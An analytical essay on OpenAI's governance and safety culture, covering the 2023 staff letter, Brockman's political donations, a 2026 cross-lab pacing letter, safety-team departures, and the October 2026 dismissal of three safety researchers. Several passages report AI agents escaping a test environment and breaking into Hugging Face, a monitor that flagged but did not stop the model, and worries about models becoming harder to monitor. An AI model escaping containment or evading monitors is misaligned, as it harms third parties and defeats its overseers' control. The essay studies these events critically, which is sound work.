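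Elon Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness and had reason to choose a critic of Altman, but she also said that Musk's company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Testimony from a few witnesses shows that an employee could support Altman's return without trusting him, but it can't show how common such doubts were among 770 people.

Some staff later turned against Altman. In April 2025, twelve former employees sided against OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's exit contracts (Fortune, 2025). Altman has said he did not know about the term that threatened departing employees' equity. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. His complaint also concerns contracts that came to light six months after the staff letter, so it is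 weak evidence of what employees thought in 2023.

There is better evidence that people feared the company would collapse. Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Campbell all gave this reason in testimony. After two years, people can remember their motives as better than they were, but Sutskever's explanation matches the apology he posted on the day of the letter, in which he promised to do "everything I can to reunite the company" (Fortune, 2023).

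This fear was partly self-fulfilling. OpenAI still had its product and customers that weekend. The main danger was that its staff would leave, and every new signature made that more likely. Even an employee with no opinion about Altman had to consider what would be left of the company if everyone else went. Similarly, in a bank run, a depositor who thinks the bank is sound may still withdraw her money once she sees other people queuing. Microsoft made the threat credible by giving the staff somewhere to go. A commentary in Fortune (2023) two days later described Microsoft as apparently waiting "with open arms".

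Employees also had money at stake. When the board fired Altman, OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell some of their shares to investors at a reported valuation of about $86 billion. A collapse would have ended the sale and made the shares close to worthless. Joshua Achiam, who defended Altman's character in public, confirmed in court in May 2026 that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). It was presumably worth much less when the staff wrote their letter in 2023, since the company's value had risen several times over by 2026.

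Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had worried about losing his equity that weekend. Sutskever said he had not, but his own lawyer told him not to reveal what he thought the equity was worth.

The share sale and the fear of collapse are hard to separate as motives, because employees who wanted the money and employees who cared only about OpenAI's mission could both want the company to survive. It would help to know whether people with large stakes signed sooner or more often than new hires with little to sell, but nobody seems to have published that comparison. Since 97% of the workforce signed, however, many people with little to sell must have signed, unless there were only a handful of them. Money is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

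The evidence of pressure is weaker. In The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony, Tasha McCauley was relaying reports to the directors that Altman and Brockman had phoned employees about an "evil coup", rather than describing calls she had heard. If the two men did make those calls, they were campaigning for their own return. The calls would not have been improper in themselves, since both men had just lost their positions and were entitled to argue their case. It is also unclear whether any call changed an employee's mind.

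Staff can feel pressure from colleagues even when nobody contacts them directly. Once about 700 people had signed, the remaining 70 or so risked standing out, and if the campaign succeeded, they would be working for a leader they had declined to support. This pressure would have mattered more for the last few dozen signatures than for the first few hundred.

Employees who had doubts about Altman probably signed the letter mainly because they feared the company would collapse, but the share sale and the growing list of names also encouraged them to sign. Nobody knows how many of the others signed because they trusted him. Even those who trusted him had not seen Sutskever's memo, so the letter is weak evidence about whether Altman had been honest with the board.

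### Brockman's political donations

In 2026, OpenAI's staff challenged Brockman, the company's president and one of the two men they had brought back. He and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour the AI industry and campaigns against those who want to regulate it more strictly. Its targets included Alex Bores, a New York State assembly member, who lost his primary for Congress.

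Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some OpenAI employees saw the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described the dispute using OpenAI's internal Slack messages. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post about its political position. In it, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for the company. About ten days after the post was published, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he and his wife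 had "no plans to donate more at this time".

The title of Lovely's article credits the employees with forcing Brockman to back down, but the timing suggests they were only part of the reason. Leading the Future had told the New York Times in February that the second payment would come by the end of March, and it still had not come when Brockman wrote his message in June. In a May interview, he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He seems to have had doubts of his own before the June exchange, though employees may already have been complaining by then.

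Brockman could afford the second payment. Slashdot puts his stake in OpenAI at $30 billion, and the payment would have been less than a thousandth of that. The drawback he described to staff was the effect on the company, which employees could worsen simply by continuing to object. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, also attributed his reversal to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it has an interest in believing this. Leading the Future and a representative of the Brockmans declined to comment to the New York Times.

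The employees won a limited concession. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and also had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman did not rule out giving more later. He never announced his decision, and outsiders learned of it only when the New York Times reported it on 30 September.

In July, a group of OpenAI employees backed the Guardrails Alliance, on the opposite side from Brockman, with more than $200,000 of their own money. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, says they had already donated the money, while Stan says they had promised to pool that amount. Either way, it was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given, so it mattered more as a public sign of disagreement than as a counterweight.

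### The July 2026 letter on pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a joint statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The signers warned that labs could be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this kind of development.

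The signers wanted the option of slowing down later, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) later overstated the letter by describing it as a call for a slowdown. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Nolan explains that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The labs therefore want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules.

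The number of signatures grew quickly. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives an early figure in its title. Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day after publication, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a breakdown by company from the first evening. Andrew Trask, who compiled it, divided the signatures at each company by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn:

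| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The LinkedIn figure for OpenAI's workforce is probably too high. Press reports in March put the workforce at about 4,500. OpenAI was growing fast, but the true share of signers could still have been as much as twice what Trask calculated. The number of OpenAI signers also rose to 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing". OpenAI dismissed all three in October, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they called a pretext.

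Even on generous assumptions, perhaps one OpenAI employee in ten signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with more than nine in ten who signed the 2023 letter. Part of the reason must be that the 2023 letter concerned whether the signers would still have a company to work for, while nobody's job depended on the later one.

Most of the signers were also not opposing their leaders. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman, long an advocate of moving quickly, said on a podcast after the Hugging Face incident, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

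Meta was more divided. The Next Web reports that on the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Mowshowitz thought SpaceX, which owns xAI, was the only lab conspicuously missing from the list.

The letter's careful wording helped it attract so many signers. Mowshowitz, who endorsed it, thinks it went about as far as it could without losing some of them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the wording was too soft. For example, he argued that "address emerging risks" could refer either to recent security failures or to machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks the drafters meant it to be.

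OpenAI's signers disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Leo Gao wrote that the world was in a deadly race and that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for it. As with the 2023 letter, the number of signatures does not show how many signers had the same reasons for making the request.

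### A check on leaders or a veto over the board

Employees have some advantages over directors as a check on leaders. They often know more. For example, OpenAI's staff built ChatGPT, while some of its directors learned of the launch on Twitter. A founder with most of the votes also cannot take away employees' power, because it does not depend on the company's charter. A lab would struggle to replace hundreds of experienced researchers at once, and its competitors would gladly hire them. Brockman had no formal duty to consult anyone about his donations, but he felt he had to answer to the staff for them.

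The first argument against relying on employees is that they own shares in the company. In 2023, most of OpenAI's directors were barred from holding a financial stake in the business, but employees with large stakes helped overrule them. Feldman and colleagues describe this as part of a longer shift from OpenAI's charitable aims toward profit. They quote two MIT professors who wrote that Altman's return left the future of AI with people "focused on speed and profits". The commentary in Fortune similarly concluded that it "looks like the money won".

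Investors and employees with shares got the outcome that protected their investment. But critics also treated the dispute as a contest between safety and commercial speed. That view relied on early reports, some from anonymous sources, that the board had acted because Altman was commercialising AI too fast. WilmerHale's review later contradicted those reports. Employees who signed the letter had therefore not been given a choice between speed and safety.

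Their shareholdings are still a problem. A check on leaders is most valuable when the people using it stand to lose something, and OpenAI's staff have not yet used theirs in a way that clearly threatened the value of their own shares. Altman's return protected that value. Brockman's second donation would have gone to a group that opposes strict regulation. It might have helped the company a little, but the effect on any one employee would have been tiny. The pacing letter comes closest, since a real slowdown could reduce every lab's earnings. But the signers asked only for the means to slow down, and a slowdown that bound all the labs would cost each of them less than slowing down alone.

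Employees elsewhere have made requests that would cost their company more money, as when Google DeepMind staff called for an end to military contracts in 2024. Such a request is a better test of staff power than one that leaders readily endorse.

Owning shares does not stop every employee from criticising the company. Achiam had more than $10 million at stake, yet he publicly criticised some of OpenAI's legal tactics and signed the pacing letter. Selling shares may also make employees more independent, because they then have less to lose by speaking up or leaving. In a tender offer, buyers offer to purchase shares from existing holders. According to *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026), a $7 billion tender offer in August 2026 changed how much of OpenAI its employees owned. But regular sales can also make employees less independent, because those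 waiting for the next sale have a reason to avoid anything that would lower the share price.

On balance, staff power seems useful for restraining a leader whose behaviour embarrasses the company, but much less dependable when restraint would make the company worth less. A board that wants to fire a chief executive therefore needs the legal right to do so and must also give employees reasons they can weigh against the danger that the company will collapse.

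This problem might be even worse for a board at Anthropic. Mowshowitz believes that founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust. If he is right, staff would not need to threaten to resign, because they could help overturn the trust's decision with their votes.

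## Safety culture and pressure to release products

Open disputes like the one over Altman's firing are rare. Most decisions that affect an AI model's safety are routine, such as how many days to spend testing it or whether to investigate an odd result a week before launch. *Safety culture* means the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in these decisions when it costs time or money. Since 2024, several people who worked on safety at OpenAI have said publicly that the company gives safety too little weight. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safeguards, and some other former staff describe the company more favourably.

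### Culture and procedure

Leaders influence a culture by the example they set in what they say, fund, praise and overlook. Risk managers call this *tone at the top*. A chief executive who says safety comes first but promotes only the managers who launch on time teaches staff to put launch dates ahead of safety.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out procedures that AI labs could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each risk would have a named owner, the board would oversee how senior managers handle risk, and independent auditors could challenge those managers. A determined lab could probably set this up within a year, but its culture would determine whether an auditor's objection delayed a launch.

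Culture is hard to change on purpose. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. Their example is a junior pilot who overrides a senior one. A good culture makes this acceptable, but the override holds only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. If managers reopen that decision every time, the junior pilot can object but cannot stop anything.

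*Normalisation of deviance* is the gradual acceptance of a breach of safety rules because earlier breaches did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) recount the disaster in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more tolerable. The night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that the seals could fail in the forecast cold. Managers had once been required to show that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. They could not, and the launch went ahead.

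No one had to be reckless for the launch to go ahead. The managers sincerely believed it was safe, unlike a company that calculates that an accident would cost less than a delay. A board can fire a manager who knowingly risks people's lives, but that would not be a sufficient remedy, because an honest successor would inherit the same schedule and habits.

Barkett and colleagues also studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They found that in all three cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels and their superiors followed the proper processes in overruling them. An AI lab could likewise complete every step in its safety framework and still drift toward weaker safety standards. For example, it might allow two weeks to test each new model, then ten days for an urgent launch, then a week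 for every launch. If it updated its rules each time, its records would show perfect compliance.

### Leike, Campbell and Robinson

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team.

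Leike explained his resignation on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer reply, he and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would accept later releases if it needed more time to meet its safety standard.

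Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest part of his account to check, because OpenAI had promised a specific share. Fortune reported within days, citing people who knew the team's work, that the team never received its 20%. The promise was ambiguous, since OpenAI had not explained how it would measure the share, and less than a quarter of the four years allowed for it had passed. Leike was not a neutral witness, because he had lost an argument over resources and soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. But OpenAI had chosen the figure itself, and it disbanded the team before keeping the promise.

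More safety staff left that summer. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the people working on the long-term dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left the company. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The company responded that it was proud of its record on safety.

Rosie Campbell, who had supported Altman's return because she feared the company would fall apart, also testified in 2026 about the safety teams OpenAI had dissolved. She had worked on one that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI. When the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its members. Campbell left the company soon afterwards. Brundage wrote at the time that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and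 that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this.

A lab that dissolves a safety team may still do as much safety work. Researchers who work within a product team may catch problems earlier than a separate group that first sees the model a week before launch, but they may also report to a manager with a deadline. In all three disasters that Barkett and colleagues studied, safety staff had lost their practical independence from the people under pressure to deliver. OpenAI dissolved two safety teams in five months, so Campbell's testimony is better evidence of lost independence than of reduced safety work.

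The most recent account, David Robinson's, is directly about culture. Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he explained why he had resigned after three and a half years at the company. 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese report that paraphrases the essay at length, says he was the lead drafter of OpenAI's current preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches.

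OpenAI calls its approach *iterative deployment*, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Robinson called it trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his view that the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule.

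Robinson's main example was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment and broke into a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to 新智元's paraphrase, Robinson wrote that OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but that they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised the alarm but did not stop the model, and two and a half hours passed before staff shut down the training run. Bot Mutiny reports that by early October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for further cases of unintended activity by its agents.

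Robinson wanted labs to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough backup that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He considered staying to fight for change, but he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about anything so large. He concluded that much of the incentive to be safer would have to come from outside. He repeated that the "culture is broken" in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

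Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because he wrote many of the procedures he now considers insufficient. But he worked on policies and reports, so he may have known less than the engineers about how the test environments failed. His remark about his colleagues' experience covers only the people he met, at a company with thousands of employees. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

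At least one person who now oversees OpenAI shares some of his concern. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, and 新智元 reports that Robinson quoted him as warning of a serious risk that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control.

People have left other labs with similar complaints. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, though the reasons varied.

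### OpenAI's case

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied to Robinson that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He also promised tighter security in research and testing, earlier detection of worrying behaviour during training, and more work with third-party evaluators, outside groups that assess a lab's models or records for risk.

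OpenAI's older argument for iterative deployment is that nobody can predict in the lab everything that millions of people will do with a model. A series of modest releases exposes misuse while the models are still too weak to do great harm, and gives governments and the public time to adapt. A lab that kept a model secret until it thought it was perfect would have less evidence about how people use it, and the release would be a bigger shock.

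The industries that Robinson admires also learned much of what they know from failure. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". But people can learn this way only from failures they can recover from. Stelling and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible or worldwide, which would leave little chance to improve afterwards. OpenAI's approach therefore makes sense as long as the next failure is likely to be small, which Robinson thinks is no longer the case.

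The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in the argument for gradual release. The agents escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, and releasing models in small steps cannot protect anyone from harm that a model does before its release.

Some insiders have defended OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, who had a financial stake in the company's success, testified in its support at the 2026 trial. But he left in July, and in October he complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little about why it had dismissed three safety researchers.

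Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI and helped build its coding agent, Codex, published a mostly positive account of working there in July 2025, soon after leaving. He thought the company took safety more seriously than its online critics supposed, and said many people there worked on it. Most of them dealt with practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, while fewer worked on theoretical ones, such as AI systems that seek power. He added that OpenAI should publish more of this work.

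But French-Owen also described a company in a hurry. According to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny*, OpenAI grew from about 1,000 employees to 3,000 in a year, which overwhelmed its processes. His team built and released Codex in seven weeks, working past 11 p.m. and at weekends. His account is compatible with much of what Leike and Robinson wrote. Nearly everyone at OpenAI could have been rushing, and the company could have employed many people to work on everyday misuse while giving less than it had promised to research on controlling far more capable systems.

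The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is that it has stopped work when stopping was expensive. According to Axios, the company announced on 18 August 2026 a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

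OpenAI described its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. Staff must prepare a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough. Each model now needs a review before employees may use it, as well as before its public release. A central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

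These pauses show that OpenAI can put safety first even when doing so costs money, though Leike's account might suggest otherwise. But both pauses followed the escape in July, and the broader halt in September came after a second failure. This fits Robinson's description of a company that improves its safeguards in response to accidents. The faster shutdown also addresses only part of the delay he described. In that case, the alarm sounded long before anyone stopped the run, and the 35-second switch shortens only the time between the order to stop and the shutdown itself.

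### Four mechanisms of drift

Barkett and colleagues identify four ways organisations come to accept danger: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. They cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They believe all four operate in AI labs, but the insider evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

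The evidence is strongest for *production pressure*, the demand for speed that makes safety work look like an obstacle. Even people who disagree about OpenAI's character agree that it moves fast. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations that are always in a rush make up lost time by reducing their safety margins. For example, the US Navy dropped safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and the submarine later sank.

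It is less clear whether the burden of proof has reversed at OpenAI, as it did at NASA. If Mira Murati's disputed account of the GPT-4 Turbo review is accurate, it is an example of a leader treating a safety check as an obstacle. The 2026 pauses are evidence against a complete reversal, because the people who wanted to stop prevailed, at least after something had gone wrong.

*False assurance from past success* means treating the absence of a disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues argue that each uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. This is plausible, but the three accounts from OpenAI offer little direct support for it. Leike complained about priorities and resources. Robinson criticised a somewhat different habit, which 新智元 describes as the belief that the company can always solve a problem once it appears. If Robinson is right, OpenAI's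 staff are reassured by having fixed past problems, whereas NASA's managers were reassured because nothing terrible had happened. OpenAI's staff would at least be looking for failures, but they would be badly prepared for the first one they could not fix.

*Structural secrecy* occurs when the way an organisation divides its work keeps safety information from the people who could act on it, even though nobody is hiding anything. At Three Mile Island, operators had learned to handle small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. French-Owen describes OpenAI as growing rapidly, with teams that unknowingly duplicated one another's work, and it seems warnings could get lost there in the same way.

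Barkett and colleagues also treat the public resignations of safety researchers as evidence of structural secrecy. Leike's resignation is a poor example of this because he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, so they had heard his concerns and decided against him.

The delayed shutdown may be a better example, though the details are scarce. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that an operator's error is a product of the environment in which it occurs. On this view, it is more useful to ask why the system left the decision to a person, and whether that person had the authority to stop an expensive run, than to blame whoever was slow to respond. Dobbe also warns about hindsight bias. If the monitoring system produces many false alarms, waiting to investigate one might have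 seemed reasonable at the time.

The comparison with Boeing is both most useful and most misleading for the last mechanism, the *erosion of independent oversight*. Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. AI labs similarly write their own safety frameworks, run most of the tests and judge the results. Robinson himself oversaw the safety reports on products that his employer wanted to launch.

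Like Boeing, AI labs rely on self-certification. But the FAA's oversight of Boeing weakened after decades of authority, whereas the labs never had a comparable regulator. Oversight of the labs has been weak from the start, though it is growing in some places as California and the EU begin to attach legal duties to the labs' frameworks.

A more general weakness of the comparison is that an observer needs a norm to judge whether an organisation is deviating. Campos and colleagues note that the FAA accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, whereas no AI developer had explicitly set such a limit. Engineers can inspect a damaged seal, but researchers often cannot tell whether a model's strange behaviour is normal or a warning. The best available norms are therefore the labs' own earlier promises, such as the commitment of 20% of computing power.

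Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift leads to failure but not how often. They also accept that AI labs are more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing was, and that resignations and rewritten policies could equally be signs that a lab is learning. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose looking at how a lab revises its safety framework. A lab that is learning would respond to new safety information and make its thresholds clearer or stricter, while one that is drifting would respond to competitors' moves and loosen its rules.

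### Culture in the published frameworks

Two companies revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released.

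Barkett and colleagues would expect drift to produce these changes, but two companies are a small sample, and neither gave a clear explanation that outsiders could assess. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify a public document while strengthening its internal practices.

The twelve companies' scores also show that they had written much more about procedure than about culture. Ten scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Far fewer described how they would make attention to risk part of everyday work or give directors a clear role in checking executives.

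| What the framework should contain | Higher scores | Lower scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders' commitment to managing risk | Amazon, Anthropic, G42 and xAI: 50% | Google DeepMind and Meta: 10% |
| Attention to risk in daily work | NVIDIA: 75%; Anthropic and xAI: 50% | Eight of twelve: 10% or less |
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI and Naver: 90% | Anthropic: 25%; nine of twelve: 10% or less |
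| An oversight body besides the board | Anthropic: 75% | Ten of twelve: 0% |

NVIDIA, better known for AI chips than for models, earned its score by promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. OpenAI did well on board oversight because its directors' Safety and Security Committee can reverse management's decisions. Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's framework, so his essay and this score don't necessarily conflict. A company's directors can have the power to stop a launch while its staff work too fast to notice what the directors need to know.

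Because the scores measure what companies promise rather than what they do, a careless company that promises a lot could outscore a careful one that writes little. For example, xAI received half marks for attention to risk partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Yet it released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, despite having committed to share evaluation results.

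Even a promise that a company keeps may achieve little. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process but did not assess the quality of that process, and they acknowledge that other scorers might have judged some passages differently. SaferAI, the group behind the study, discloses that it had helped G42 write its framework.

To score a lab's practice, an evaluator would need records of how often safety findings delayed a launch, who objected to the launches that went ahead, and how managers answered. Labs rarely publish such records. Barkett and colleagues recommend that labs document every safety objection, reply to it in writing, and refer it to someone outside the chain of managers responsible for the launch. These steps would help auditors as well as the person objecting. But outsiders would learn the evaluation's results only if the evaluator were free to publish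 them, and none of the twelve companies had promised in its framework not to interfere with an outside evaluator's findings.

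## Speaking up, confidentiality and retaliation

A lab has a *speak-up culture* if its staff can raise concerns without fear of punishment. *Retaliation* means punishing someone for raising a concern, whatever reason the employer gives. Retaliation is especially hard to identify at AI labs because they have real secrets. A competitor or a foreign government could save a lot of work by learning how a lab trained its best model, and a description of a security flaw could help someone exploit it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The allegation is unproven, but it helps explain why the company might be strict about confidential information.

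The facts that make a safety warning convincing, such as test results or details of a model's design, are often ones the company is entitled to keep private. If a lab fires a researcher for taking them outside, the two may disagree about whether the dismissal is enforcement or punishment, and it can be both. For example, if everyone on a team breaks a rule about sharing documents and the company fires only the person who has been criticising its leaders, the dismissal is retaliation even though that person broke the rule.

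### How to tell enforcement from punishment

A company that is enforcing a rule can usually name the rule, what the employee did to break it, and when. Putting this in writing at the time stops the company from replacing a weak explanation with a better one later. The employee's privacy or a likely lawsuit may be a good reason not to publish the details, but not to withhold them from the employee. A vague explanation is suspicious, but it does not prove retaliation, because most American employers can legally dismiss people without giving a reason and their lawyers often advise them to say little.

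It also helps to know how the company treated other people who did the same thing. If it warned an engineer who sent a confidential file to a friend but dismissed a safety researcher who sent a similar file to an evaluator, it should be able to explain the difference. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because companies don't publish their disciplinary records.

The timing of a dismissal is easier to check but also easier to misread. An employee who shows a confidential document to an outsider may be both raising a concern and breaking a rule. If the employee is dismissed a week later, the dismissal may look like a response to the concern, but the timing can't show which of the two led to it.

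An employee who was told to work with an outside group can't fairly be punished for talking to it, but the permission may have limits. For example, a researcher who is allowed to discuss one incident with an evaluator may not be allowed to describe the design of an unreleased model.

The best evidence would come from an independent review by someone who does not report to the people behind the dismissal. The reviewer would read the records and hear both sides, and could also check the disciplinary records and the permissions. But the review would help outsiders only if the company let the reviewer publish enough of it.

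### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that the Journal named nobody at first, then, citing anonymous sources, identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three say they did not tell the press.

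All three had worked on problems that OpenAI's leaders also called important. Korbak and Balesni studied *chain-of-thought monitorability*, how well people can catch a model's bad behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Both helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Wang co-led the programme that prepared OpenAI's safety cases.

According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact and wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He said nobody told him what he had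 done wrong or when, or put anything in writing.

Balesni's account is similar. According to NPR, he wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies ever sharing. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable, which required a lot of contact with outsiders. In the joint letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

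Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said the executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, so she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The researchers published their letter to the directors' Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI groups, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, on 8 October. They denied leaking information to The Information, a news site that had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's new models might be harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak had damaged their own work because they were trying to get several companies to agree on limits. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they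 said OpenAI had never raised with them.

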